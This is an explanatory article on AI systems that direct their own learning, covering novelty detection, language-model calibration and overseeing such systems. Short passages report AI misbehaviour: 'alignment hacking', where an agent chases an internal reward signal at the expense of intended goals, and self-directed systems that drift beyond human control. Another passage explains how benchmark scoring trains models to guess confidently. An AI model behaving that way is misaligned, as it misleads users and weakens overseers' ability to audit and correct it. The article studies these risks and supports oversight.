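# Self-directed learning by AI systems: how machines learn from new environments without human guidance, and how people can oversee it

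## What does it mean for an AI system to direct its own learning?

Self-directed learning in artificial intelligence (AI) is learning in which the system, rather than a person, chooses what to learn, from what data, and when. The idea comes partly from education research, where it describes adults who plan their own studies, and partly from developmental psychology and robotics, where researchers have long wanted machines that learn the way toddlers do. Engineers decide what most AI systems will learn, train them, and release them in a finished state. By late 2026, though, some experimental systems were making several of these choices themselves.

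### How people make a standard model

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the network, engineers assemble data, write an objective (a formula that scores the network's output), and run a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. They also decide the order of the data, the size of the adjustments, and when to stop.

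Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through at least two rounds of training. In the first, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and the objective rewards correct prediction of the next word or piece of a word. In the second, called post-training, engineers refine the model for particular uses, often by having it produce answers and making highly rated answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. People run both rounds, and Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare the process to an assembly line where engineers and data scientists prepare different data for one component after another.

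The engineers then freeze the weights and release the model. The period of use that follows is called deployment. A deployed model may just answer questions, or it may run as an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps. A system's environment is everything outside it that it can interact with, such as a website, a game or a kitchen.

A model can behave unpredictably on inputs that differ in kind from the ones it trained on. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, because a dataset's distribution is the kinds of input it contains and how often each occurs. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger dataset cannot solve this problem, because real life keeps changing and always contains rare cases that nobody collected. Engineers usually respond by gathering more suitable data and training the model further. A system that could learn from the environment where it works would not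 have to wait for them to do this.

### Six decisions

Learning involves six decisions. Someone or something has to notice a gap, choose what to learn, get the data, judge whether the learning worked, store the result, and stop. The table compares ordinary training, continual learning (which goes on after deployment), and self-directed learning. Continual learning usually isn't autonomous. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI Autonomy* that in the standard research version, users or engineers still give the system each new task and its training data.

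| Decision | Ordinary training | Continual learning, usual form | Self-directed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Engineers | Engineers or users | The system |
| Choosing what to learn | Engineers | Engineers, one task after another | The system |
| Getting the data | Engineers | Engineers or users | The system, by acting, searching or asking |
| Judging the result | Engineers' objective and tests | Engineers' tests or users' feedback | The system, sometimes with an outside check |
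| Storing it | Training program, on the engineers' schedule | A method the engineers picked | The system |
| Stopping | Engineers | Engineers | The system |

Many methods give the machine one decision and leave the rest to people. In active learning, the program picks which examples from an existing pool a person should label, so it controls only part of the data-gathering. In some robotics work, a robot learns new object names year-round from a human teacher, but the teacher chooses the objects. Calling a system "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of the six decisions it makes.

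### The robot that asks for a name

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson, et al., 2021) starts from what it calls the closed-world assumption, that a system in use will meet only classes of things that were in its training. Open-world learning drops this assumption. The system can flag something new, but people label it and engineers start the update. In self-initiated open-world learning, the agent both flags what is new and starts the update, after deployment and without an engineer.

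Their running example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees John, whom it has met, it greets him by name. When someone walks in whom it hasn't met, its vision system compares the face with every face it has learned, and if even the closest match is too far off, the robot treats the person as new. It welcomes the guest and asks for his name. When he answers "David", the robot takes some pictures, labels them "David", and trains itself on that small dataset without going back over the guests it already recognises. The next time it sees David, it greets him by name.

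A real lobby is more complicated, and most of the framework deals with those complications. The stranger could be a courier or a dog. Before it responds, the robot has to characterise the stranger using its existing knowledge. A person with luggage is probably a guest, a person without luggage is not the robot's responsibility, and an animal should be reported to the staff. A relevance module filters out novelties that don't affect the robot's job, such as a new piece of furniture. A risk module assesses the harm a mistake could cause, which for this robot is an offended guest and perhaps a bad review. For a self-driving car with the same architecture, a mistake could cause a death, so the car slows down or stops by default when it meets something it cannot characterise.

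The robot makes most of the six decisions, but within narrow limits. People gave it the job of greeting guests, and that job determines which gaps in its knowledge count. It learns without engineers but still needs other people, because David supplies the one fact that matters, his name, and nobody checks it. If a guest gives a false name as a joke, the robot learns it as the real one. Liu and colleagues list this among their open problems. They write that such a system will inevitably pick up some wrong knowledge and needs a way to find and revise it, and that little research had addressed how.

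The hotel robot is a thought experiment, but Liu's group did build a chatbot called CML (Command Matching and Learning), which turns typed commands into actions such as switching off a light. A developer writes a few example phrasings for each action. When a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and nothing matches, the program asks the user to pick from the known commands that come closest. It then adds the new phrasing to its list for that action, with a blank in place of "the kitchen", and can recognize it for every later user. If it has no confident guess, it asks the user to rephrase, because a list of irrelevant options would make the user trust it less. CML can learn new phrasings for its existing actions but cannot add new actions, and it treats every unknown command as worth learning.

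### A system that picks its own tasks, data and model

*Self-directed Machine Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Xie, 2022) applies the term from education most literally. It follows the educator Malcolm Knowles's 1975 definition, under which self-directed learners take the initiative in diagnosing their needs, setting goals, finding resources, choosing strategies and evaluating outcomes. Knowles added that they may do so "with or without the assistance of others", so a robot that asks a guest for a name would still count as self-directed.

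Liu's robot learns a new face with a method that engineers built, whereas the system of Zhu and colleagues would choose the method as well. It selects its tasks, training data, model design, the optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights, and the metrics for judging the outcome. A component the researchers call self-awareness guides the selection. Despite its name, it is just a record of the machine's own resources (computing speed, free memory), its available tasks and strategies, and stored facts about the world.

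They write the process as optimisation problems on six levels, each of which uses the solutions from the levels below it. The first level builds the self-awareness record. The second picks tasks from a list and puts them in order. The third picks training examples for each task and a model design. The fourth picks an optimiser, and the fifth trains the weights. The sixth evaluates the trained models on a validation set (data held back for testing) and adjusts higher-level parameters to improve the next pass through all six levels.

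In this formulation, people still provide the description of the target application, the validation set, and the candidate tasks, data and optimisers from which the machine chooses. The equations also leave out one of the five promised choices, the evaluation metric, because the validation loss at the top level is given. This may be no great loss, since a system that could rewrite its own measure of success might find an easy one, but it means people still decide how to judge results. The two worked cases are a rescue robot that infers how to open a window from how it opens a door, and a program that writes software. Both are designs without experiments, and the robot's map of similar jobs starts from a small one that experts drew up.

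### Systems A, B and M

The 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who did the work at Meta, is more ambitious. They argue that AI relies on human experts to direct its learning, and they propose a three-part architecture to change this.

System A learns by observing a stream of data and adjusting itself to predict the parts it has not seen, such as the next word in a sentence or the next frame of a video. Infants do something similar between six and twelve months, when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language and worse at telling apart foreign ones. The method scales well, but System A cannot decide which data would be useful to get next, and it is hard to separate cause from correlation by observation alone.

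System B learns by acting. It tries things in pursuit of a goal and adjusts its behaviour to the feedback, much as a child learns to walk. It can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward, which are rarely available in real settings.

System A and System B can each make up for some of what the other lacks. A can give B a compact description of the situation and predict what each action would do, so B needs less blind trial and error. A can also supply an intrinsic reward, which the AI system computes for itself. B earns this reward for going where A's predictions fail, because there is something to learn there. In return, B's movements give A better data than it would get by staying still. Engineers have already combined the two in game-playing programs such as MuZero, but they fixed in advance how and when each part learns.

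System M, the meta-controller, would take over that job. It reads a small number of summary signals and sends switching commands, but does not handle images, sounds or motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues sort the signals into epistemic ones (prediction error, uncertainty, novelty, learning gain), bodily ones (energy level, damage) and built-in triggers of the kind that make a baby look at a face. The switching commands connect or disconnect data paths between A, B and a memory of past episodes, and put each part into learning mode or plain running mode.

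A household robot with this design might encounter an unfamiliar latch. When it wrongly predicts how the latch will move, the error signal rises. M then opens the path from the camera to A's learning process and switches B from pursuing its errand to trying out movements. As the error falls, M closes the learning path and B returns to the errand. Later, while the robot charges, M can disconnect the sensors and motors and run stored episodes of the latch through A and B for further training, which is roughly what brains seem to do in sleep. In the proposal, M is a fixed table of rules for when to explore, plan and act, and the robot does not revise it in its lifetime.

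The proposed way to produce the table copies evolution, because the three parts depend on one another and can't be built one at a time. A needs the data that B's actions produce, B needs A's perception, and M needs trustworthy signals from both. A set of numbers φ serves as a genome and specifies A₀, B₀ and M, the agent's starting state. In the inner loop, the agent learns in a simulated environment, and M governs each update from Aᵢ and Bᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁ and Bᵢ₊₁. At the end of the agent's life, a fitness function L scores the whole sequence from A₀ and B₀ to A_K and B_K, and the outer loop changes φ so that the next generation scores better. People write the fitness function and provide the environments. M handles everything else that engineers now do by hand, including filtering data and setting the curriculum (the order in which the agent learns things).

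Much depends on the two handcrafted parts. The fitness function defines what counts as a successful life, so a flaw in it would affect every agent the outer loop produces. The search would also take a formidable amount of computation, because each lifetime yields only one data point for the outer loop. It needs millions of simulated lives, each with learning over millions of data points. The authors suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and unpredictable, but they have not tested this. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, and the authors say fully autonomous, broad learning systems are "probably decades away".

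### Do deployed models really learn nothing?

The paper starts from the claim that current AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed. If this means that their weights don't change, it is accurate for ordinary released models. As a claim about what deployed systems can do, it has quickly become outdated.

A model's output depends on its weights and its context, the text in front of it at that moment, so it can behave differently after twenty moves of a game than after one, with the same weights. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* tests this directly with small, unfamiliar puzzle games that come with no instructions or stated goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the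 notes it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% when the test software also preserved its reasoning between requests. With that reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup, which The Decoder attributes to the setup discarding its reasoning after every action. The models kept what they learned about a game in the retained text. Most workplaces, however, lack the fixed rules and definite endings of these games.

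A model can learn from its context without directing that learning. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), success on four robot tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8% with no change to the weights, but the added context came from demonstrations in the training data, and the benefit depended on how closely those covered the test. Much of the work on saved memory isn't self-directed either. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had a frozen model handle 97 simulated bank-customer requests four times each. After every conversation, the benchmark's grader gave a verdict and the model wrote a short rule into a searchable store. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of a version without the store when the verdict was only right or wrong, and 2.6 times when failures also came with the correct sequence of actions. The test came from the company that makes the memory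 system. It also repeated the same requests, so some of the gain is closer to having seen the answer than to having acquired a skill.

The best evidence against the claim comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. A starting file described the agent as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave it a task or a reward. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the context, leaving only the files in the agent's workspace. After thirty hours, the researchers set goals that the agents had not known about and compared thirteen experienced agents with thirteen fresh copies. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh copies. Eight experienced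 agents and two fresh copies built more than two five-block towers, which requires discovering that throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks. The experienced agents did better on three of the four goals and about the same on the last. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change.

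These agents made five of the six decisions. They found the gaps, picked the activities, produced the data, drew the conclusions and wrote them down. The experimenters decided when to stop, and a program prompted an agent to continue whenever it paused.

Defenders of the original claim can also cite the deletion experiment. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an external store can hold useful knowledge without changing what the model can do when the store is absent. Without its notes, the model is exactly as able as it was on the day of its release. Dupoux and colleagues likewise regard existing methods of adapting during use as minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who acquires a whole language. The disagreement is largely about what to count as the learner. On the island, the agent, meaning the model together with its files, learned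 a good deal even though the model's weights did not change. Whether notes can ever substitute for changed weights is a separate question, which depends on where a system keeps what it learns. For anyone who has to rely on a deployed system or answer for it, the agent is the more useful unit, because its behaviour is what changes.

### Adaptability against control

One of the four risks that Dupoux and colleagues name in the kind of system they want to build is alignment hacking. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but from day to day animals follow stand-in signals such as pleasure or curiosity, which can lead them into addiction or self-harm. A machine that runs on internal rewards could similarly pursue a signal even when doing so no longer serves its intended purpose. Another risk is misplaced trust, since people may grow attached to a machine that learns like a child, which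 may make them easier to manipulate. A third is that a robot's moral status becomes an open question if it learns from signals that work like pain or fear.

The remaining risk is that the more freedom a system has to explore and learn, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to the objectives people intended. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it or constrain it. Cloos and colleagues see the same problem in their far simpler agents, where self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and they recommend extra monitoring and enclosed places to explore.

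The tension seems to arise because engineers can check a system as they make the six decisions. An engineer who selects training data also looks at it, and an engineer who decides when to update a model can decide to test it first. If the system makes those decisions instead, these checks are lost unless someone deliberately restores them. Commercial pressure discourages that. Tablan and colleagues list a new round of safety evaluations among the costs of every weight update, which many organisations find prohibitive, and they propose saved notes as a way for a system to improve without changing its weights.

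## How can a system tell that it has met something it does not know?

A system that directs its own learning must first notice a gap in what it knows. Most research on this concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs will label a photo of a truck as one or the other, so engineers add a detector, which computes a score meant to show when an input doesn't belong to any known category. The hotel robot used a simple detector when it compared each guest's face with the faces it had learned.

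### A new look or a new category

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways data can be out-of-distribution. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. The paper's example is a classifier trained on photos of dogs on grass that then receives a photo of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, typically because a new category has appeared, such as foxes. If X is the input and Y its correct label, a covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), while a semantic shift changes P(Y|X).

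The two shifts call for different responses. A good classifier should label the dog in the raincoat "dog", but it should flag the fox, which has no correct label on its list. A self-directed learner that confuses the two cases will either create a new category for dogs in raincoats or label its fox pictures "dog".

It is hard to train a network both to flag new categories and to recognize familiar ones that look different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a large set of unrelated pictures. The classifier became better at flagging most kinds of new category, but its accuracy on familiar categories with a changed look fell by more than 10%.

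A single input also rarely shows whether data comes from a new distribution, because a distribution describes a whole stream of data. A photo of a strange-looking dog may just be a rare example from the same stream as the training photos. Detectors therefore give each input a score, and engineers choose a threshold, usually one that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They base it on familiar inputs because those are the only ones they have in advance.

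### Four detectors

Before it gives an answer, a classifier computes a number for each category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The simplest detector flags an input if its highest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this works better than one might expect. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is far too high for an image with no digit in it, but it usually gave real digits an even higher one. If one picks a digit and a noise image at random, the digit has the higher score about 90% of the time. Researchers call this figure the AUROC, and random guessing would give 50%. The method did worse when the new data resembled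 the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80% against tweets but only 61% against blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy suggests novelty. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives one input the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. A second input gets the logits (8, 5, 4), each 4 higher. All three exponentials grow by the same factor, so the top probability is still 0.94, but the energy drops to −8.07. With a threshold of −6, the energy detector would flag the first input and pass the second,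 while the softmax detector can't distinguish them.

This happens with real images too. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a familiar photo with a picture of a house number, which the classifier had no category for. The classifier's top probability was 1.0 for the familiar photo and 0.99 for the house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

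Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the network, where it has condensed the input into a list of numbers called features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale each list to length 1 and measure how far a new input's features z lie from those of every training image. They sort the distances and take the k-th smallest:

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

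If rₖ is above the threshold, the detector flags the input. The detector used k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 images. An older alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far z lies from the centre μ of the closest category. It uses a matrix Σ to adjust for how widely the training features spread in each direction. The squared distance is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Sun and colleagues compared all these scores on the same classifier, which was trained to sort small photos into ten categories. The table gives the percentage of novel images each detector missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

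| Novel images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60 | 54 | 9 | 28 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45 | 10 | 68 | 19 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 55 | 28 | 6 | 25 |
| Textures | 66 | 55 | 23 | 27 |
| Places (Places365) | 62 | 43 | 84 | 48 |
| Average | 58 | 38 | 38 | 29 |

The nearest-neighbour detector had the lowest average miss rate, but it wasn't the best on any of the five sets. The Mahalanobis detector missed 6% of one set and 84% of another, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't predict how much it will miss. A different training method, which pulls images of the same category together in feature space, cut the nearest-neighbour detector's average miss rate to 11%.

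One can also train several networks and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks with the same training data but different random starting weights. If pₘ is the prediction of network m and p̄ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

D(x) = Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the categories, is zero if two predictions match and grows as they diverge. If one of two networks gives "cat" 90% and the other gives "dog" 90%, D is about 0.74. If both give 50% to each, D is zero, although neither can decide. Disagreement can thus separate a gap in training from a photo that is simply ambiguous, which the softmax score cannot do. The price is several times the computation. It can also fail when a novel input happens to resemble a known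 one. The researchers showed letters to networks that had learned only digits, and the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Why most alarms can be false

If novel inputs are rare, even a good detector mostly flags familiar ones. For example, a detector might catch 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If it processed 100,000 inputs, of which 100 were novel, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

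This imaginary detector is better than the ones in the table, the best of which catches only 71% of novel images on average at the same 5% false alarm rate. Research benchmarks can hide the problem because they often contain about as many novel inputs as familiar ones. If half of the 100,000 inputs were novel, 95% of the imaginary detector's alarms would be real. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and they also report a measure that takes the proportions into account.

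A system that trained itself on everything it flagged would train almost entirely on things it already knew. For half the alarms to be real while the detector still caught 95 of the 100 novel inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Engineers can lower the rate by moving the threshold, but then the detector misses more novel inputs. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a missed novelty does far more harm in a self-driving car than in the hotel robot.

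### What detection can and cannot guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They count detection as learnable if, for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of models can reach as it sees more examples. They prove that if all combinations are allowed, no algorithm can do this unless its family of models is trivial.

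One obstacle is that familiar and novel data can overlap. A blurred photo might show a dog, which the system knows, or a fox, which it does not. Even if one model in the family is perfect on the familiar data and another is perfect on the novel data, no model can be perfect on both where they overlap. The best compromise depends on how common novel inputs are, which cannot be learned from the training data.

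Detection can fail even when familiar and novel data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for model families that meet three conditions. The family has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension). For every possible input, it contains some model that would flag that input as novel. There is also no upper limit on how many inputs its models can accept as familiar. However much familiar data the algorithm gets, gaps remain between the examples, and novel data could lie in any of them.

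They also found cases where detection is learnable. If familiar and novel data never overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. A more useful case is when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that the limits also apply when detection is measured by AUROC. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

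Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, although they strengthen one of the negative results. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel data is not enough for learning, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary without limit from case to case. But a simple rule works if novel data always lie more than some distance τ from familiar data. The detector accepts everything within τ of a training example, since none of it can be novel, and flags the rest. With enough examples, the accepted region covers nearly all familiar inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector works in much the same way, but in practice nobody knows τ or can be sure that such a gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties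 like this gap.

### Uncertainty is not the same as novelty

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail for a more basic reason. Softmax and energy scores come from a network trained to choose between known categories, so they mainly reflect how hard that choice is. An input can be easy to classify and still be new. If a classifier tells cars from trucks by a few features, and a dog has the truck-like ones, the classifier will label it a truck with high confidence.

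A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar kind of picture. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, contain several objects, so the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Uncertainty scores distinguished these photos from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across fourteen image classifiers, uncertainty-based detectors missed more than 60% of novel images on average at the usual threshold.

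Feature-based detectors have a related weakness, because training doesn't reward a network for learning features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, their features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing.

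The researchers tested several obvious remedies:

- They added a "none of these" category to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- They measured uncertainty about the network's own weights, which is roughly what disagreement between networks captures. As the familiar training data grew, this uncertainty shrank and detection became worse.
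- They used larger networks with more training data. This helped, but slowly. Even with the largest, which had trained on images from across the internet, no feature-based detector could have reached an AUROC of 95% on a hard set of novel images.

The argument is convincing for classifiers trained only on their own categories, but it does not show that novelty is undetectable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks, and that broad initial training usually helps. A system that acts also has evidence that a classifier lacks, because it can compare its predictions with what happens and explore when they differ.

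Even a perfect novelty detector would not identify what a system needs to learn, because some novelty is harmless, like the new furniture in the hotel lobby, and some failures involve nothing new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the detector was built for. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but there may be too few training images of it. The detector may also have failed to learn a third sign that was in its training data. A distance score could easily rate that last sign as familiar, because similar images were in the training set. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, in which someone alters an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it.

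### Do language models know what they don't know?

A large language model has trained on text about almost everything, so its training data has no clear boundary. A question about an obscure person's birthday contains only familiar words and looks just like one about a famous person's. It is more useful to test whether the model can identify when its answer is likely to be wrong.

The classifier methods do not carry over easily. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. They then tested it on sentence pairs from two other collections, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs. The uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the first collection and more than 92% of the second, so they barely distinguished new pairs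 from familiar ones. However, the first collection uses the same three labels, so its pairs differ from the familiar ones more in appearance than in category, and BART may not have needed to flag them.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating how often they are right. The type of question may explain part of the difference, because a multiple-choice test lists the correct answer among the options and an agent at work rarely gets such a list.

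Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples of questions without answer options in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, but the correct number is 1. These examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how often models make such errors.

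Results from 2026 suggest that models differ a lot in how well they recognise what they don't know. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the website Live in the Future reports a "hallucination rate" of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The site doesn't define the rate, but it may be how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. It can't be the share of all answers that were wrong, because GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. It also scored highest of the three on a general index of ability, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at recognising its limits. All three companies have since released newer models.

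### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace false answers to both rounds of training. Their analysis of the first round begins with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

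error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first round of training. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one, so its error rate in sorting is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The error rate in writing must then be close to 1. A model that names a date for such a person will almost always be wrong, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

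We can estimate how many facts a model will get wrong from how many appear only once in its training text. If many birthdays appear exactly once in a large body of text, many others probably do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a model that has completed only its first round of training to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

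Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess. The same researchers made this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Tests are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human raters often prefer confident answers, and their ratings shape the reward in post-training.

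Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because they doubt that a few extra tests for false answers would change what developers aim for. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that false answers are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. This seems compatible with a proof, described in *The System Hallucination Scale*, that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". A model could therefore avoid stating falsehoods without knowing everything, as a self-directed learner must do to find the gaps in its knowledge.

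Until training changes, people can check a model from outside. Kalai and colleagues cite work that detects false answers by asking a model related questions and looking for inconsistencies. This resembles measuring disagreement between several networks, but needs only one. It would have caught the three birthdays, because at most one could have been right. It would not catch a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

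## How can it decide what is worth learning?

A system that has found gaps in its knowledge has to choose which ones to fill, because there are usually more than it has time for and some cannot be filled. Computer scientists first worked on a simpler problem, in which the learner has to study everything on a fixed list and chooses only the order.

### Choosing the order

*The Power of Self-Directed Learning* (Goldman and Sloan, 1994) gives the example of an allergist who must test every patient for every allergen. A strong dose under the skin takes one visit but gives highly allergic patients a bad reaction. Starting with a weak scratch test avoids the reaction, but patients who aren't highly allergic then have to come back for the strong dose. The allergist predicts the better option for each patient, and the results show whether the prediction was right. All the tests have to happen eventually,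 so the allergist tries to put them in the order that leads to the fewest wrong predictions.

In the general model, an unknown rule from a known family gives every item in a finite set a yes-or-no label. The learner picks an item, predicts its label and sees the right answer, then picks another. Only mistakes cost anything. The difficulty of a family of rules is the number of mistakes that the best learner A makes on the worst rule f:

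M = min_A max_f mistakes(A, f)

Suppose 1,000 bottles of milk are lined up by age, and every bottle past some unknown age is sour. Anywhere from 0 to 1,000 bottles could be fresh, so there are 1,001 possible cut-offs. If an adversary picks the order in which the learner judges the bottles, it can start with the middle one and declare the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. About half the cut-offs still fit that answer, and the adversary can do the same with those. The number of remaining cut-offs falls from 1,001 to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, by which point the learner has made 9 mistakes.

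A learner that picks its own order can start with the freshest bottle and work toward the oldest, predicting "fresh" each time. When it reaches the first sour bottle, its prediction is wrong, but it then knows that all the older bottles are sour, so it makes at most 1 mistake.

Goldman and Sloan found other families of rules that a learner can work out with very few mistakes. For example, a lock might open whenever certain switches are on, whatever the position of the others. The learner starts with every switch off, then turns on each switch alone, then every pair and so on, always predicting that the lock will stay shut. The first time it opens, only the necessary switches are on, so one mistake reveals the whole rule. With 20 switches, however, the learner may have to try more than a million combinations. Ben-David and Eiron (1998), in *Self-Directed Learning and Its Relation to the VC-Dimension*,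 proved a general trade-off in which an algorithm that asks fewer questions must make more mistakes.

Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024) extended these results in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, which defines a quantity equal to the minimum number of mistakes for any family of rules. It is 1 for cut-offs like the milk example. For rules whose answer is "yes" inside a box with d dimensions, it is 2d, because the learner may need one mistake for each side of the box. Goldman and Sloan had found only 2 mistakes for boxes on a complete grid of points. The newer figure is higher because it covers the worst possible selection of points.

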